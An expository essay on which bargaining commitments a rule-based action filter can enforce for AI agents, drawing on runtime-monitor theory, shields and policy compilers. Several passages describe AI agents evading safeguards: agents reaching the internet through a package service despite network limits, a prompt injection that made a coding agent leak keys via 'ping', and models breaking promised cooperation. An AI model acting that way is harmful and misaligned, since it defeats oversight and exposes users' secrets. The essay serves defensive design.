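# Can a Simple Rule-Based Checker Enforce an AI Agent's Bargaining Commitments?

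## What an action filter checks and what a bargaining commitment says

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or company by calling tools to send messages, place orders or pay invoices. Some of these agents now bargain. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic ran a week-long classified market for employees of its San Francisco office. Its Claude models did all the haggling, with $100 each to spend. *Project Deal*, the company's account of the trial, reports 186 deals over real goods. Businesses have begun to do the same with tighter controls. Shao (2026), in *AWS Marketplace lets AI agents buy software autonomously*, reports that Amazon's cloud marketplace lets companies give an agent a budget and rules for choosing software.

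A small program can check whether a bargaining agent stays within its budget, but negotiators also make promises that are much harder to check, such as to split something fairly or to act in good faith. Anyone who builds or relies on a bargaining agent needs to know which of its promises a short, readable program can enforce, and what enforcing the rest would require.

A *commitment* is a promise about future conduct that an agent makes to the other party in a bargain, the *counterparty*, and that some mechanism should enforce. The counterparty decides whether to rely on it. A commitment is *credible* when the counterparty has good reason to expect the agent to keep it.

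### Why a bargainer gains from tying its own hands

In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 achieves little, because the seller knows the buyer would rather pay $19,000 than lose the house. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet can either accept $16,000 or keep the house.

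The device has weaknesses that carry over to software. It works only if the seller can see and understand it; otherwise the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing. If the seller has meanwhile bound himself to $19,000 in the same way, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one. The seller can also offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet, so anyone with the power to cancel a commitment becomes a party to the negotiation.

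Other commitments reassure the counterparty instead of pressuring it. Schelling points out that a corporation's exposure to lawsuits, which looks like a burden, gives it the power to borrow money or sign a contract. Any agreement that leaves someone an incentive to cheat needs a promise that the other side can believe. He also describes a human version of the arrangement we are considering, in which a negotiator carries instructions he cannot change, and his opponent can see both the instructions and that he cannot change them.

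### Why the counterparty would rather read a short program

An AI agent's promise is weak assurance if nothing enforces it. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) call such promises cheap talk in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, meaning statements that can be made or broken without penalty. An operator can start and delete agents at will, so an agent may have no lasting reputation to lose. A supplier also can't confirm the promise by inspecting the buyer's agent. The agent's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, which the supplier can seldom access, and no single weight contains a rule such as "price at most 110".

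Wyse and colleagues tested what binding promises change by having language models play a board game against copies of themselves. Each step uses a chip that matches the colour of the square, and often only the partner holds the right colour. Players can promise to supply chips for each other's later steps, but nothing forces them to keep these promises. Averaged over six models, players failed to supply 32% of the promised chips, ranging from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen-3-30B. Some of these failures occurred because the player had run out of chips. In another version, the players first negotiated a contract, a language model condensed it into a short structured record of who supplies the chip for which square, both players approved the record, and the game's code carried it out. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both finished in 79% of games with these contracts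 and in 61% with no contract.

A third version kept the contract in ordinary prose and had a judge model reread the negotiation at every turn. Both players then finished only 46% of the time. This is weaker evidence for code over prose than it seems, because the two kinds of contract covered about as many squares, and players with a prose contract also proposed fewer additional deals (1.4 per game, against 3.0 with a coded one). On boards where only one player needed the other, the coded contract raised the dependent player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the independent player's. The independent players had not yet learned to ask for more in return for a credible promise. All six models date from 2025, so newer ones may break promises at different rates, though the incentive to break them remains.

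Game theorists have long studied how players can commit by showing their code. In Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium*, from 2004, each player commits to a program that the other can inspect before play begins. *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this approach runs into trouble when the other side cannot fully inspect the code, or when somebody can modify it after the inspection. A page of rules can be fully inspected, unlike a neural network. But it can still be modified, which raises Schelling's worry about the third party again, since whoever can edit the rules can release the buyer.

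A *checker* is a program outside the agent's neural network that inspects each action the agent proposes and allows or blocks it. The simplest checker is an *action filter*, which applies fixed rules to the fields of an action and to a short record of past actions. Each rule tests a *predicate*, a condition that is either true or false, such as "the price is above 110." A second language model could inspect the actions instead, but the supplier could not read that network either.

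*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, proposes the same arrangement for computer security reasons. It treats the model inside an agent as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an application. A separate *reference monitor* permits or rejects each request according to a written policy. Anyone can then explain a decision by pointing to the rule behind it, and engineers can check the policy and its enforcement against a specification instead of only testing known attacks.

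None of this helps if the agent can get around the monitor. The paper discusses an incident in which OpenAI's agents had restricted direct network connections during internal training and evaluation. They reached the internet through a shared service for downloading software packages, which made the requests for them, and then compromised systems at OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. Similarly, every route by which an agent can make an offer has to pass through the bargaining checker.

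### The shield and what it takes for granted

The action filter is similar to the *shield*, a well-studied device that Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues designed for agents that learn by trial and error from rewards (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). One of their examples is a controller for a hot-water tank, which holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Opening the valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

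Before the agent starts work, the designers supply a specification of what must never happen. It has to be a *safety property*, which means that every violation can be identified at a definite point in the record and cannot be repaired later. The designers also supply an *abstraction*, a coarse finite-state model of how the environment can respond to each action. For the tank, the abstraction contains the limits on inflow and outflow.

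An algorithm then combines the two into a game. The environment picks the next observation, the agent's side picks the next action, and the agent's side loses if the specification ever fails. The algorithm finds every state from which the agent's side can avoid losing whatever the environment does. The shield's job at run time is to keep the system inside that set:

1. The agent proposes an action.
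2. The shield receives this action together with a label for the current state, such as the water level.
3. If the action is certain to lead to another state in the winning set, the shield passes it on unchanged.
4. If not, the shield replaces it with an action that does stay in the set.

Because the game accounts for later steps, the shield intervenes well before anything goes wrong. It forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres a second could add 6 litres, and at 99 litres it would be too late to close the valve. In one variant, the agent submits a ranked list of actions and the shield takes the first safe one. In another, the shield acts first and gives the agent a menu of safe actions. Replacing a bid needs care in a negotiation, because the replacement is itself an offer that the other side may accept. A filter that refuses the bid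 and lets the agent try again avoids this problem.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the specification and that it forbids an action only if, under the abstraction, that action could lead to a violation. Neither proof depends on how the agent works inside, which would suit a supplier who can't interpret the agent's network, but both depend on the abstraction. The paper assumes that a suitable abstraction exists. If the world behaves in a way the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won and the guarantee no longer holds.

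The labels also need a source. In an experiment with the Atari game *Seaquest*, the agent steered a submarine using only the picture on the screen. Its shield also needed the submarine's depth, the remaining oxygen and the number of divers on board, which the experimenters took directly from the game simulator's state. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their method is that it needs some model of which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable, which seems right, because a program can't judge an action without information about the conditions that determine whether it is safe. A tank's gauge or a game's simulator can provide that information, but a negotiation provides only bids and messages, so somebody must supply anything else a rule refers to.

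### The semantic gap

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term *semantic gap* for the general form of this difficulty, in which people express policies at one level of abstraction and a program must enforce them at another. Conventional computers keep the gap small by using layers and enforcing each rule at a layer where the relevant information is available. The core of the operating system controls which files a browser may write to, but it does not distinguish between websites, so the browser controls which cookies each site receives. An agent turns a plain English request directly into tool calls, without such intermediate layers. A policy like "do not share sensitive data" depends on the word *sensitive*, whose meaning changes with context and which formal policy languages cannot express.

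The paper describes an attack that exploited this gap. Claude Code, a programming agent, required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it let the network command "ping" run without approval. Attackers hid instructions in a code file that led the agent to read secret keys from the user's machine and put them in the address that "ping" looked up. The lookup sent the keys to the attackers' server. The attack worked because the rule checked the command's name and not the data's destination, which is what the people behind the rule cared about.

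In bargaining, the semantic gap is the gap between the terms in which a commitment is stated and the data available to the checker. The problem predates software. Schelling gives the example of a country that agrees to stimulate exports "as much as possible". Because exports depend on many things besides the government's efforts, nobody can reliably measure whether it has complied. In security, the user or administrator who writes the policy is usually the one it protects, but in a bargain the other party relies on the commitment and has little reason to accept the promisor's own reading of a vague word.

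### Six commitments to a supplier

Suppose that a manufacturer sends an AI agent to buy a part. The manufacturer is the agent's *principal*, the party for whom it acts, and each unit of the part is worth 120 to it. The agent makes six commitments to a supplier:

- (a) It will never bid above 110.
- (b) It will never spend more than 50,000 a month with one supplier.
- (c) It will pay an agreed penalty if it refuses a delivery.
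- (d) It will leave the supplier at least 40% of the gains from the deal.
- (e) It will never concede to a threat.
- (f) It will negotiate with a sincere intention to agree.

The first repeats Schelling's house example. At a price of 115, the manufacturer would still gain 5 on each unit, so a supplier who knows this has reason to hold out for 115 unless something stops the agent from paying it. In (d), the gains are the part's value to the buyer minus the supplier's cost of providing it. A *threat* in (e) is an announcement that the speaker will harm the listener, at some loss to itself, unless the listener gives something up.

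Now the agent proposes a bid. The action filter receives a handful of fields, the last of them from its own record of earlier purchases:

```
action:            bid
supplier:          S-14
part:              P-207
unit_price:        112
quantity:          150
spent_this_month:  31000
```

To enforce (a), the filter compares the unit price with 110. The price is 112, so it blocks the bid. The supplier can read that rule in a few seconds and predict how it will treat any bid. The only other requirement is that nothing except a bid in this form counts as an offer. Otherwise the agent could write "we would pay 115" in an ordinary message and leave the price field empty.

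Next the agent proposes a message:

```
action:    message
supplier:  S-14
sent:      2026-12-04 10:42
text:      "We would like to settle this week.
            What is your best price for 150 units?"
```

The filter cannot determine whether sending this message keeps commitment (f), because that depends on what the buyer plans to do with the answer. Suppose one buyer needs the part and will sign if the price is right, while another has already settled on a rival supplier and wants a low quote to show that rival. Both could send this message at the same minute, and the filter would receive identical fields. A fixed rule gives identical inputs the same verdict, so it must get one of the two buyers wrong. A longer record would not solve this, because the second buyer can keep writing whatever the first would until it is time to sign, and sincere buyers sometimes walk away then too. For an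 AI agent, the plan is in the network, which the supplier could not read.

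## Sorting a commitment by what its violation depends on

Detecting that an agent has broken a price cap requires different information than detecting that it has broken a promise of sincerity. Whoever builds a checker should identify the information each commitment requires before writing any rules, since the checker may never receive it. For the six commitments to the supplier, this information ranges from the fields of one action to the agent's reasons, with the history of actions, a fact about the world and the meaning of a message in between.

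Whether an order breaks the monthly limit in (b) depends on what the agent has already spent. Suppose it has spent 31,000 with supplier S-14 and now places two identical orders, each for 150 units at 110. Each order costs 16,500, so the first brings the total to 47,500 and the second to 64,000. The second order breaks the limit, but nobody could tell that from the order alone. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, describe the same problem in office work, where reading a customer database is harmless and so is emailing an outsider, but doing one after the other may leak data. They add that two agents can jointly break a rule that each of them keeps. If the manufacturer runs two buying agents and each spends 30,000 with S-14, each agent's own record shows spending within the limit, although the company has spent 60,000. The filter therefore needs one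 record for the whole company.

For (d), even a complete record is not enough. Suppose the agent bids 105 for a part worth 120 to the manufacturer. If the part costs the supplier 90, the deal creates gains of 30 and the supplier gets 15 of them, which is half. If it costs 100, the gains are 20 and the supplier gets 5, a quarter. Whether the bid keeps the commitment therefore depends on the supplier's cost.

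| Commitment | What someone must know to see a breach | Does the action filter have it? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Never bid above 110 | The price field of one bid | Yes |
| (b) Never spend more than 50,000 a month with one supplier | The history of orders, and the date | Yes, if every order passes through it |
| (c) Pay a penalty after refusing a delivery | The history of refusals and payments, and the time since each refusal | Yes, if someone reports the refusals |
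| (d) Leave the supplier at least 40% of the gains | A fact about the world: the supplier's cost | No |
| (e) Never concede to a threat | The meaning of the supplier's messages, and the history of bids | It has the words and the bids, but no rule for the meaning |
| (f) Negotiate with a sincere intention to agree | The agent's reasons | No |

A filter that can only block actions cannot enforce the penalty in (c), because of when the breach appears. The penalty still looks easy by this test, since a filter can hold all the data it needs.

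### When a breach shows in the record

A *trace* is a list of events in the order they happen. Here is a short one under the price cap:

```
bid 104,  bid 108,  bid 112
```

After two bids the agent has kept its word. After the third it has broken it, and nothing it does later can help, because the bid of 112 stays in the record. Computer scientists call such a beginning a *bad prefix*: however the trace continues, it violates the requirement. The cap is a safety property because every trace that violates it has a bad prefix. If P is the set of permitted traces, the definition is:

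```
P is a safety property if, for every trace x outside P,
there is a number n such that the first n events of x,
followed by any continuation y, are still outside P.
```

Now suppose that (c) has no deadline, and the agent refuses a delivery and carries on bargaining:

```
refuse delivery,  bid 104,  bid 106,  bid 107, ...
```

If an agent promises to pay a supplier but sets no deadline, the supplier can never point to an event that broke the promise, since the next event might be the payment. A requirement is a *liveness property* if every finite record can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Such a promise is a poor one to rely on, because the supplier could wait ten years and the agent could still say it was going to pay.

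Many promises mix safety and liveness. In "After refusing a delivery, pay the penalty, and place no new order before paying", the payment is the liveness part and the ban on new orders is the safety part. Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved in the 1980s that every requirement on single traces splits into one safety property and one liveness property. A designer can therefore separate the safety part, which a checker can watch, from the liveness part, which needs some other arrangement.

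### What a checker can enforce by blocking

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it works by watching a program's steps and stopping the program when the next step would break the policy. The monitor observes a single run, so the policy must be a test that each run passes or fails by itself. It cannot observe future steps, so it must stop a run whose record is already unacceptable, even if the program would have corrected the problem a moment later. If it rejects a run, it must do so after a finite number of steps. Any policy that meets these conditions is a safety property.

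Schneider's monitor stops the whole program, whereas an action filter refuses one action and lets the agent try another. He points out that adding this milder response would not make more policies enforceable. His analysis also implies that several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so a builder can write and test a separate rule for each commitment. A stricter policy also enforces a looser one, but it blocks some conduct that the looser one permits, and in the extreme case it blocks everything.

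*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies *edit automata*, more powerful monitors that can hold back an action and insert actions of their own. Suppose the manufacturer promises that every purchase order comes with a deposit. When the agent proposes an order, the automaton holds it but makes it appear to the agent that the order was sent. It releases the order only when the agent proposes the deposit, and then sends both. If an order without its deposit counts as a violation, this requirement is not a safety property, because the agent can repair the violation by paying.

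Ligatti and colleagues prove that edit automata can enforce what they call *renewal properties*, provided that a program can decide whether a finite record is valid and that an empty record counts as valid. An infinite trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes are valid. The class includes every safety property and some liveness properties, but it excludes obligations that overlap without end. For example, an agent might refuse a second delivery before paying the penalty for the first, refuse a third before paying for the second, and so on forever. It eventually pays every penalty but always owes at least one, so an automaton that held back its actions until it owed nothing would never release them.

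Holding back an action also fails when the agent needs a response to it. As Ligatti and colleagues note, a monitor cannot pretend to have sent an email, wait for the answer, and then decide whether to send it. Most moves in a negotiation have the same problem, since the supplier cannot respond to a bid that the checker is holding back. An earlier report, *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003), shows what happens when the monitor must release each valid action before it looks at the next. If the program can propose any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions.

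### Ray's theorem

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts these results to AI agents that take irreversible actions, such as sending emails and moving money. The checker in his model decides on each action before it takes effect. It can use the record of actions already carried out, the proposed action, and the answers to a fixed list of predicates, Π. The checker *effectively enforces* a policy if it is both *sound* and *transparent*. It is sound if it never lets a bad prefix through, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters anything in a stream of proposals that complies with the policy.

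The rules take the form of a *register automaton*. This is a machine with finitely many internal states, a few slots for stored values, and counters such as a running total for each supplier. It moves from state to state according to a permitted set of tests, T, for example whether a total plus the new amount exceeds a constant. Let Good(P) be the set of finite records that contain no bad prefix of P, and let RA[T; Π] stand for everything that a deterministic machine with these tests and predicates can recognise. Ray's Theorem 1 then says, for any policy P that permits at least one trace:

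```
A deterministic checker with tests T and predicates Π
can effectively enforce P

    if and only if

P is a safety property  and  Good(P) ∈ RA[T; Π].
```

A commitment is enforceable when every breach can be identified at a definite point in the record and the rule language can express the difference between records with a breach and records without one.

One half of the proof shows how to build the checker. The checker runs the machine alongside the agent, works out which state each proposed action would lead to, and blocks the action if that state is bad. The record therefore never contains a bad prefix, which is all that compliance with a safety property requires. An agent that follows the policy never proposes an action that leads to a bad state, so the checker never interferes with it.

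For the other half, Ray assumes that a checker enforces some P that is not a safety property. Some trace x then violates P even though every finite prefix of x also begins some permitted trace. If the agent proposes x one event at a time, the record so far and the proposed action at each step match those on some permitted trace, where transparency requires the checker to allow the action. A deterministic checker gives the same answer to the same input, so it allows every action in x as well. The whole of x therefore happens, which contradicts the assumption that the checker is sound. Ray shows that a randomized checker runs into the same problem. He then turns the checker itself into the required machine, which reads a record and rejects at the first action the checker would have refused. This machine accepts exactly the records in Good(P).

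Ray's example of a policy that falls outside the theorem is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The checker must rule on the payment when the agent proposes it, before it can know whether a confirmation will follow. It may therefore allow a violation or block an agent that would have confirmed. An edit automaton would hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, and Ray argues that irreversibility rules this out. This claim is a little too strong, because a payment order can wait in a queue before anyone executes it. However, holding the payment doesn't work when the confirmation can't happen until the payment goes through, which is fairly common in trade.

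### The answers that the theorem takes for granted

The theorem holds relative to the available predicates, Π, and assumes that each one is always evaluated correctly. Ray contrasts two rules for an assistant that handles email and payments. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient depends only on amounts and dates. A ban on emailing personal data to unapproved recipients depends on whether a text contains personal data, which the assistant can check only with a fallible judge.

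Commitment (e) resembles the email ban. Put "is this message a threat?" into Π, and the rest of the rule is tiny. When the answer is yes, the machine stores the agent's latest bid as a ceiling, and from then on it blocks anything higher:

```
bid 100
message from supplier      (threat? yes)
bid 104                    blocked
```

By Theorem 1, this version of (e) is as enforceable as the price cap. But if the answer on the second line is wrongly "no", the checker allows the bid of 104 even though it follows its rules correctly. The proof covers the small task of applying the rules but not the harder task of getting correct answers. When a fallible classifier supplies the answers, Ray replaces the guarantee with statements about error rates.

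Ray defines a predicate as a function of the record and the proposed action, a further restriction that matters for (d) and (f). If the record and action are the same, the predicate must give the same answer for a supplier whose cost is 90 as for one whose cost is 100, and for a sincere buyer as for an insincere one. Somebody could add the supplier's cost to the record, but there is no obvious field to add for sincerity. Ligatti and colleagues had already noted that their own monitors may fail when a policy depends on a value hidden from them.

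Before accepting a claim that a checker has "provably" enforced a commitment, a supplier should therefore ask who or what decides whether each of the checker's predicates is true, and from which data.

### A penalty that nobody can force the agent to pay

Adding a deadline to (c) repairs the first problem with it. Suppose that the agent must pay within 14 days of refusing a delivery:

```
refuse delivery,  day 1,  day 2,  ...  day 14,  day 15
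```

If no payment appears before day 15, the record up to that point is a bad prefix, and the supplier can point to the date of the breach. The deadline makes the commitment a safety property. A checker that can only block actions still cannot enforce it, because the passing of a day completes the breach, and the checker cannot block that.

Schneider had already noted that his monitors cannot enforce some safety properties for this reason. His example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. A monitor cannot enforce this rule by stopping the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule instead counts the program's own steps, stopping the program works because no further steps occur. Counting steps does not help a supplier, who is waiting in real time.

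*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turned the observation into a general test. It divides events into *controllable* ones, which a monitor can prevent, and *observable* ones, which it can only watch. A policy is enforceable only if the event that makes a breach final is always controllable. Two technical conditions must also hold: a program must be able to decide whether a finite record can still belong to a permitted trace, and the empty record must be permitted. Together, the three conditions are also sufficient.

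Two of their examples fit the supplier's case. The first policy forbids any login for at least three time units after a failure. The monitor can enforce this policy because it can block the login, even though it cannot prevent the failure. Commitment (e) is similar, since a checker cannot stop a supplier from making threats but can block the higher bid that would follow. The second policy demands a delivery within three time units of each request. Three clock ticks after a request, the record is still acceptable because the delivery may yet come. If the clock ticks again before the delivery, the policy is broken, and there was no action the monitor could have blocked to prevent this. For the same reason, a checker cannot enforce the penalty with a deadline.

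Whether the agent exceeds the monthly limit of 50,000 can also depend on the supplier. Suppose the agent has spent 31,000 and has two bids of 16,500 open with S-14. Either purchase alone would keep the total below the limit, but if the supplier accepts both, the total is 64,000. The checker can observe the supplier's acceptance but can't prevent it. The rule must therefore count open bids as money already spent and block the second bid when the agent makes it.

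Basin and colleagues show that if a finite-state machine can describe a policy, a program can decide whether the policy is enforceable, given a list of the events that the monitor cannot prevent. If the policy is enforceable, the program can also construct the monitor. The test can take a lot of computation in the worst case, but a builder could apply it to a short rule set before promising anything.

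Blocking can still put pressure on an agent that owes a penalty. Schneider gives a rule under which a service provider, once a customer has paid, may do nothing except deliver the service. Similarly, after a refused delivery, the filter could block every action except the penalty payment, so an agent that wants to keep trading would have to pay. Schneider says his rule does not guarantee the service, because the provider can stop acting altogether. A manufacturer could also stop, or start a new agent under a different checker, so the pressure depends on how much it needs to keep the current agent running.

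Alternatively, the checker could pay the penalty itself. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate inserted actions with a San Francisco cable car, whose passengers must show a ticket before or after boarding. Their monitor shows the ticket for them as soon as they board, which does no harm if they show it again. Paying a penalty twice would do harm, so a checker for (c) should wait until the last day and pay only if it finds no earlier payment. It would also need its own authority over an account with money in it, so the supplier would be relying on the account as well as on the rules.

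### A promise that no single record can confirm

A checker cannot enforce some commitments even if it can observe everything the agent does. Suppose the manufacturer audited the supplier last year and still has a confidential file on the supplier's costs. The agent promises, "My offer did not depend on your private data."

The file gives the cost as 90, and the agent offers 104. It might have offered 104 regardless of the file, or it might have calculated the offer from the file. Finding out requires a second run in which only the file differs. If the file gives a cost of 100 and the agent now offers 108, comparing the two runs shows that the offer depends on the file, which a single run couldn't show.

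Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, developed a theory of such requirements. An ordinary requirement is a set of permitted traces, and a system satisfies it if each of its traces belongs to the set. A *hyperproperty* is a set of permitted systems, where each system is the whole collection of traces that it can produce. One of their examples, *observational determinism*, says that a system must look the same to an outsider whenever it starts from the same public information. Adapted to the supplier's case, with T as the set of all the agent's possible runs, it becomes:

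```
For all runs t and t′ in T:
if t and t′ have the same public inputs,
then t and t′ contain the same offers.
```

Checking the condition requires comparing runs, but a negotiation produces only one. The supplier could ask for trial runs with invented cost files. A difference between two runs would then show that the agent breaks its promise, provided the agent always makes the same offer when nothing changes. Language models often vary from run to run, so the test would have to compare many offers for each file, and it would still cover only the files tried.

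Promises about averages can have the same form. Clarkson and Schneider contrast a limit on the mean response time within each run, which is an ordinary requirement, with a limit on the mean over all runs, which is a hyperproperty. A company's promise to treat its suppliers equally well on average covers many negotiations, so no single negotiation can show whether the company kept it.

Blocking can create a breach of this kind, but never a breach of a safety property. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that chooses at random whether to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. If some of its behaviour is removed so that it always outputs the secret bit, it reveals the secret. Similarly, suppose the buying agent chooses between offers of 104 and 108 without looking at the file, while a checker uses the file to enforce (d). If the supplier's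 cost is 90, both offers leave the supplier more than 40% of the gains. If the cost is 100, an offer of 104 leaves the supplier only 4 of the 20 in gains, so the checker blocks it and allows only 108. The checker has therefore made the offers depend on private data that the agent ignored.

The usual solution is to enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property. Schneider's example is a rule against sending any message after reading a file. Similarly, the filter here could refuse all bids from an agent that has opened the cost file. This prevents accepted bids from depending on the file's contents, as long as the contents cannot reach the agent by another route. However, it also blocks an agent that opened the file for a good reason and would have ignored it when bidding.

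### Whether a rule set can ever block anything

Once a commitment has passed these tests and somebody has written the rules, a supplier who reads them will want to know that they can block something. A rule against bids "above 110 and below 100" looks like a restriction but never blocks a bid, because no bid is both. Such a flaw could be hard to see in a longer rule set. Ray asks whether a program can decide, for any given rule set, if there is some sequence of actions that the rules would stop.

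The answer depends on how the rules may use counters. If they may raise and lower two counters and test whether each is at zero, no program can decide the question in general. Ray proves this by translating the *two-counter machine*, a very simple computer that can carry out any computation, into a set of rules. The rules block an action exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can tell for every such machine whether it will halt. The checker still works because it only has to apply the rules to the next action.

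Ray also describes a more restricted rule language for which the question is decidable. Counters may only go up, each rule compares one counter with a fixed number, never with another counter, and the total for one supplier must not affect the rule for another. An analysis program then needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rules, although it may take a very long time. Two simplifications make this possible. Once a total exceeds the largest number any rule compares it with, its exact value no longer matters, so for the limit of 50,000 the program can treat every higher total as 50,001. And if any supplier's total can reach the limit, the program can show this with a single supplier and need not consider combinations of suppliers.

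The monthly limit fits this language. Its counter never has to go back to zero, because the filter can keep a separate total for each pair of supplier and month, with a trusted clock supplying the month. Small additions can take a rule outside the language, such as a refund for returned goods, which would lower a total, or "never spend more with S-14 than with S-9", which would compare two totals. These additions remove the general guarantee that an analysis will finish within a known amount of memory, so a builder who wants the supplier to be able to check the rules has a reason to leave them out. Neither makes a particular rule set impossible to analyse, and because real budgets have upper bounds, an exhaustive search is possible in principle.

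## Turning a written commitment into rules

Commitments (a) and (b), the price cap and the monthly limit, are safety properties, and the action filter receives the data needed to check them. But they are written in English, and someone has to translate them into rules that a program can apply. Several research groups have built systems in which a language model does most of this translation. Their results show how much of ordinary written policy can become rules and what tends to go wrong during translation.

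### What the prose leaves out

*ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects keep for AI coding agents. Language models helped extract 2,116 statements from the files, and human reviewers checked a sample of 100. Of the 2,116 statements, 1,361 were policies, meaning they required, forbade or set a condition on something the agent does. The rest described the project.

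About 17% of the policies were purely semantic, meaning they concerned the agent's reasoning, communication or style, as in "Always explain your reasoning before changes". A program can't tell from a record of system actions whether the agent complied with these. The other 83% concerned something a program could observe: the contents of a file (38% of all policies), a single action such as running a command (29%), or a sequence of actions (16%).

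Most of the observable policies were still not ready to enforce. Only 26.4% were self-contained, meaning they named every command and file a rule would need, as "Never push to main directly" does. Another 64.2% needed facts about the project. "Run the full test suite before committing" can't become a rule until someone finds out which command runs the project's tests. The remaining 9.4% depended on the current task. Enforcing "Do not update dependencies without approval", for example, requires knowing whether anyone has approved this particular update. Policies about sequences were the least complete, with 95% needing project or task context.

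By this standard, the price cap is nearly self-contained once the parties have chosen the currency and agreed whether the price includes delivery. The monthly limit is less so, because someone has to decide which companies count as one supplier, whether a month is a calendar month, and whether the manufacturer "spends" money when it bids, when the supplier accepts, or when the manufacturer pays.

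ActPlane has the coding agent supply such context, because the agent has already read the project's files. The agent can add rules that restrict it further, but it can't weaken rules loaded before it started. This is sensible in a software project, but in a bargain, an agent that decides what counts as "one supplier" is defining its own promise. A supplier should therefore want these details settled before the negotiation starts.

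### Four passes from a sentence to a rule

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a company's written policy into rules for an agent's tool calls. Their checker, which they call the gate, then applies the rules to every call. Each rule has five parts, as in this one for an airline's booking agent:

```
id:         AIR-AUTO-FBD-09
type:       forbidden
guards:     book_reservation
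predicate:  too_many_passengers
clause:     "Each reservation can have at most five passengers."
```

A *forbidden* rule blocks a call while its predicate is true, and a *precondition* blocks a call until its predicate becomes true. If the fact a predicate depends on is missing, a forbidden rule lets the call through, while a precondition blocks it. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for clauses about approval and authorization.

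The predicates come from a fixed list that engineers write in advance, with 34 entries across three areas of customer service. For each predicate, the engineers also write the code that evaluates it, a list of the tools that can satisfy it, and a list of the call arguments it reads. What remains for the compiler is to match each sentence of the policy to a predicate and to the tools it should guard. It does this in four passes:

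1. **Parse.** Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses and notes which section each one came from.
2. **Extract.** A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It can only complete the phrase "block when ...", using a condition from the list, and code then works out whether the result is a forbidden rule or a precondition. In an earlier version, where the model wrote rules freely, it sometimes reversed them and blocked what the policy allowed. Because the model's output varies, this pass runs five times.
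3. **Resolve.** Ordinary code checks each candidate against the lists of tools and predicates, and repairs or rejects defective ones. A majority vote over the five runs then removes unstable candidates.
4. **Materialise.** Code writes out the surviving rules with their source clauses, plus a report of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model, and the gate doesn't use one at all, so each decision takes microseconds.

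Only 10 of the 79 candidates from the airline policy became rules, and only 5 of the 53 from a retailer's policy. Most of this reduction is harmless, because five runs over the same text find the same rule several times. The compiler merged 42 airline and 45 retail candidates into others as duplicates, and rejected 27 airline and 3 retail candidates.

### The rule that blocked authentication

The language model made mistakes more often than the rejection count suggests, because the compiler also repaired some candidates. In total, 37% of the airline candidates and 13% of the retail ones had structural defects, meaning that they named real tools but could not have worked as written.

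The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation by looking up the customer's email address, or name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication succeeded, including the two lookup tools that perform authentication. The agent could therefore never authenticate anyone, and every tool stayed blocked. Four of the 53 retail candidates had this defect. The compiler already has a list of the tools that can satisfy each predicate, so it fixes the defect by removing those tools from the list of tools the rule blocks.

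Five other airline candidates required the customer's approval for actions that only read data, such as checking a flight's status. Eight candidates used a predicate that reads an argument the guarded tool does not have, and five required authentication in an airline system with no tool for it. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of mistake, so a better translator doesn't remove the need for checks. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks and compiled a fixed pool of candidates, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

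The compiler checks each rule for deadlocks separately, so two rules can both pass and still block each other. Suppose a manufacturer promises never to place an order before paying the deposit, and its accounting policy forbids paying a deposit before an order has been placed. The manufacturer could follow either rule alone, but following both would prevent all purchases.

Structural checks also can't show that a rule matches the meaning of its clause. A telecom company's policy required checking that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned this into a rule against sending a payment request while a bill was overdue, which is the only time such a request makes sense. The rule passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying the rule over recorded conversations, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations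 that ended successfully. A builder could test bargaining rules on old negotiations this way. Replay finds rules that block too much, but it doesn't find clauses that the compiler left without a rule.

### Whose statements count as facts

The gate evaluates its predicates using a store of facts, which it adds to only from tool results and the user's messages, never from anything the agent writes. An agent's statements are unreliable evidence because they may repeat text that an attacker planted in a document. If a file contains "the user has approved this transfer" and the agent repeats it, the store does not change and the gate still blocks the transfer.

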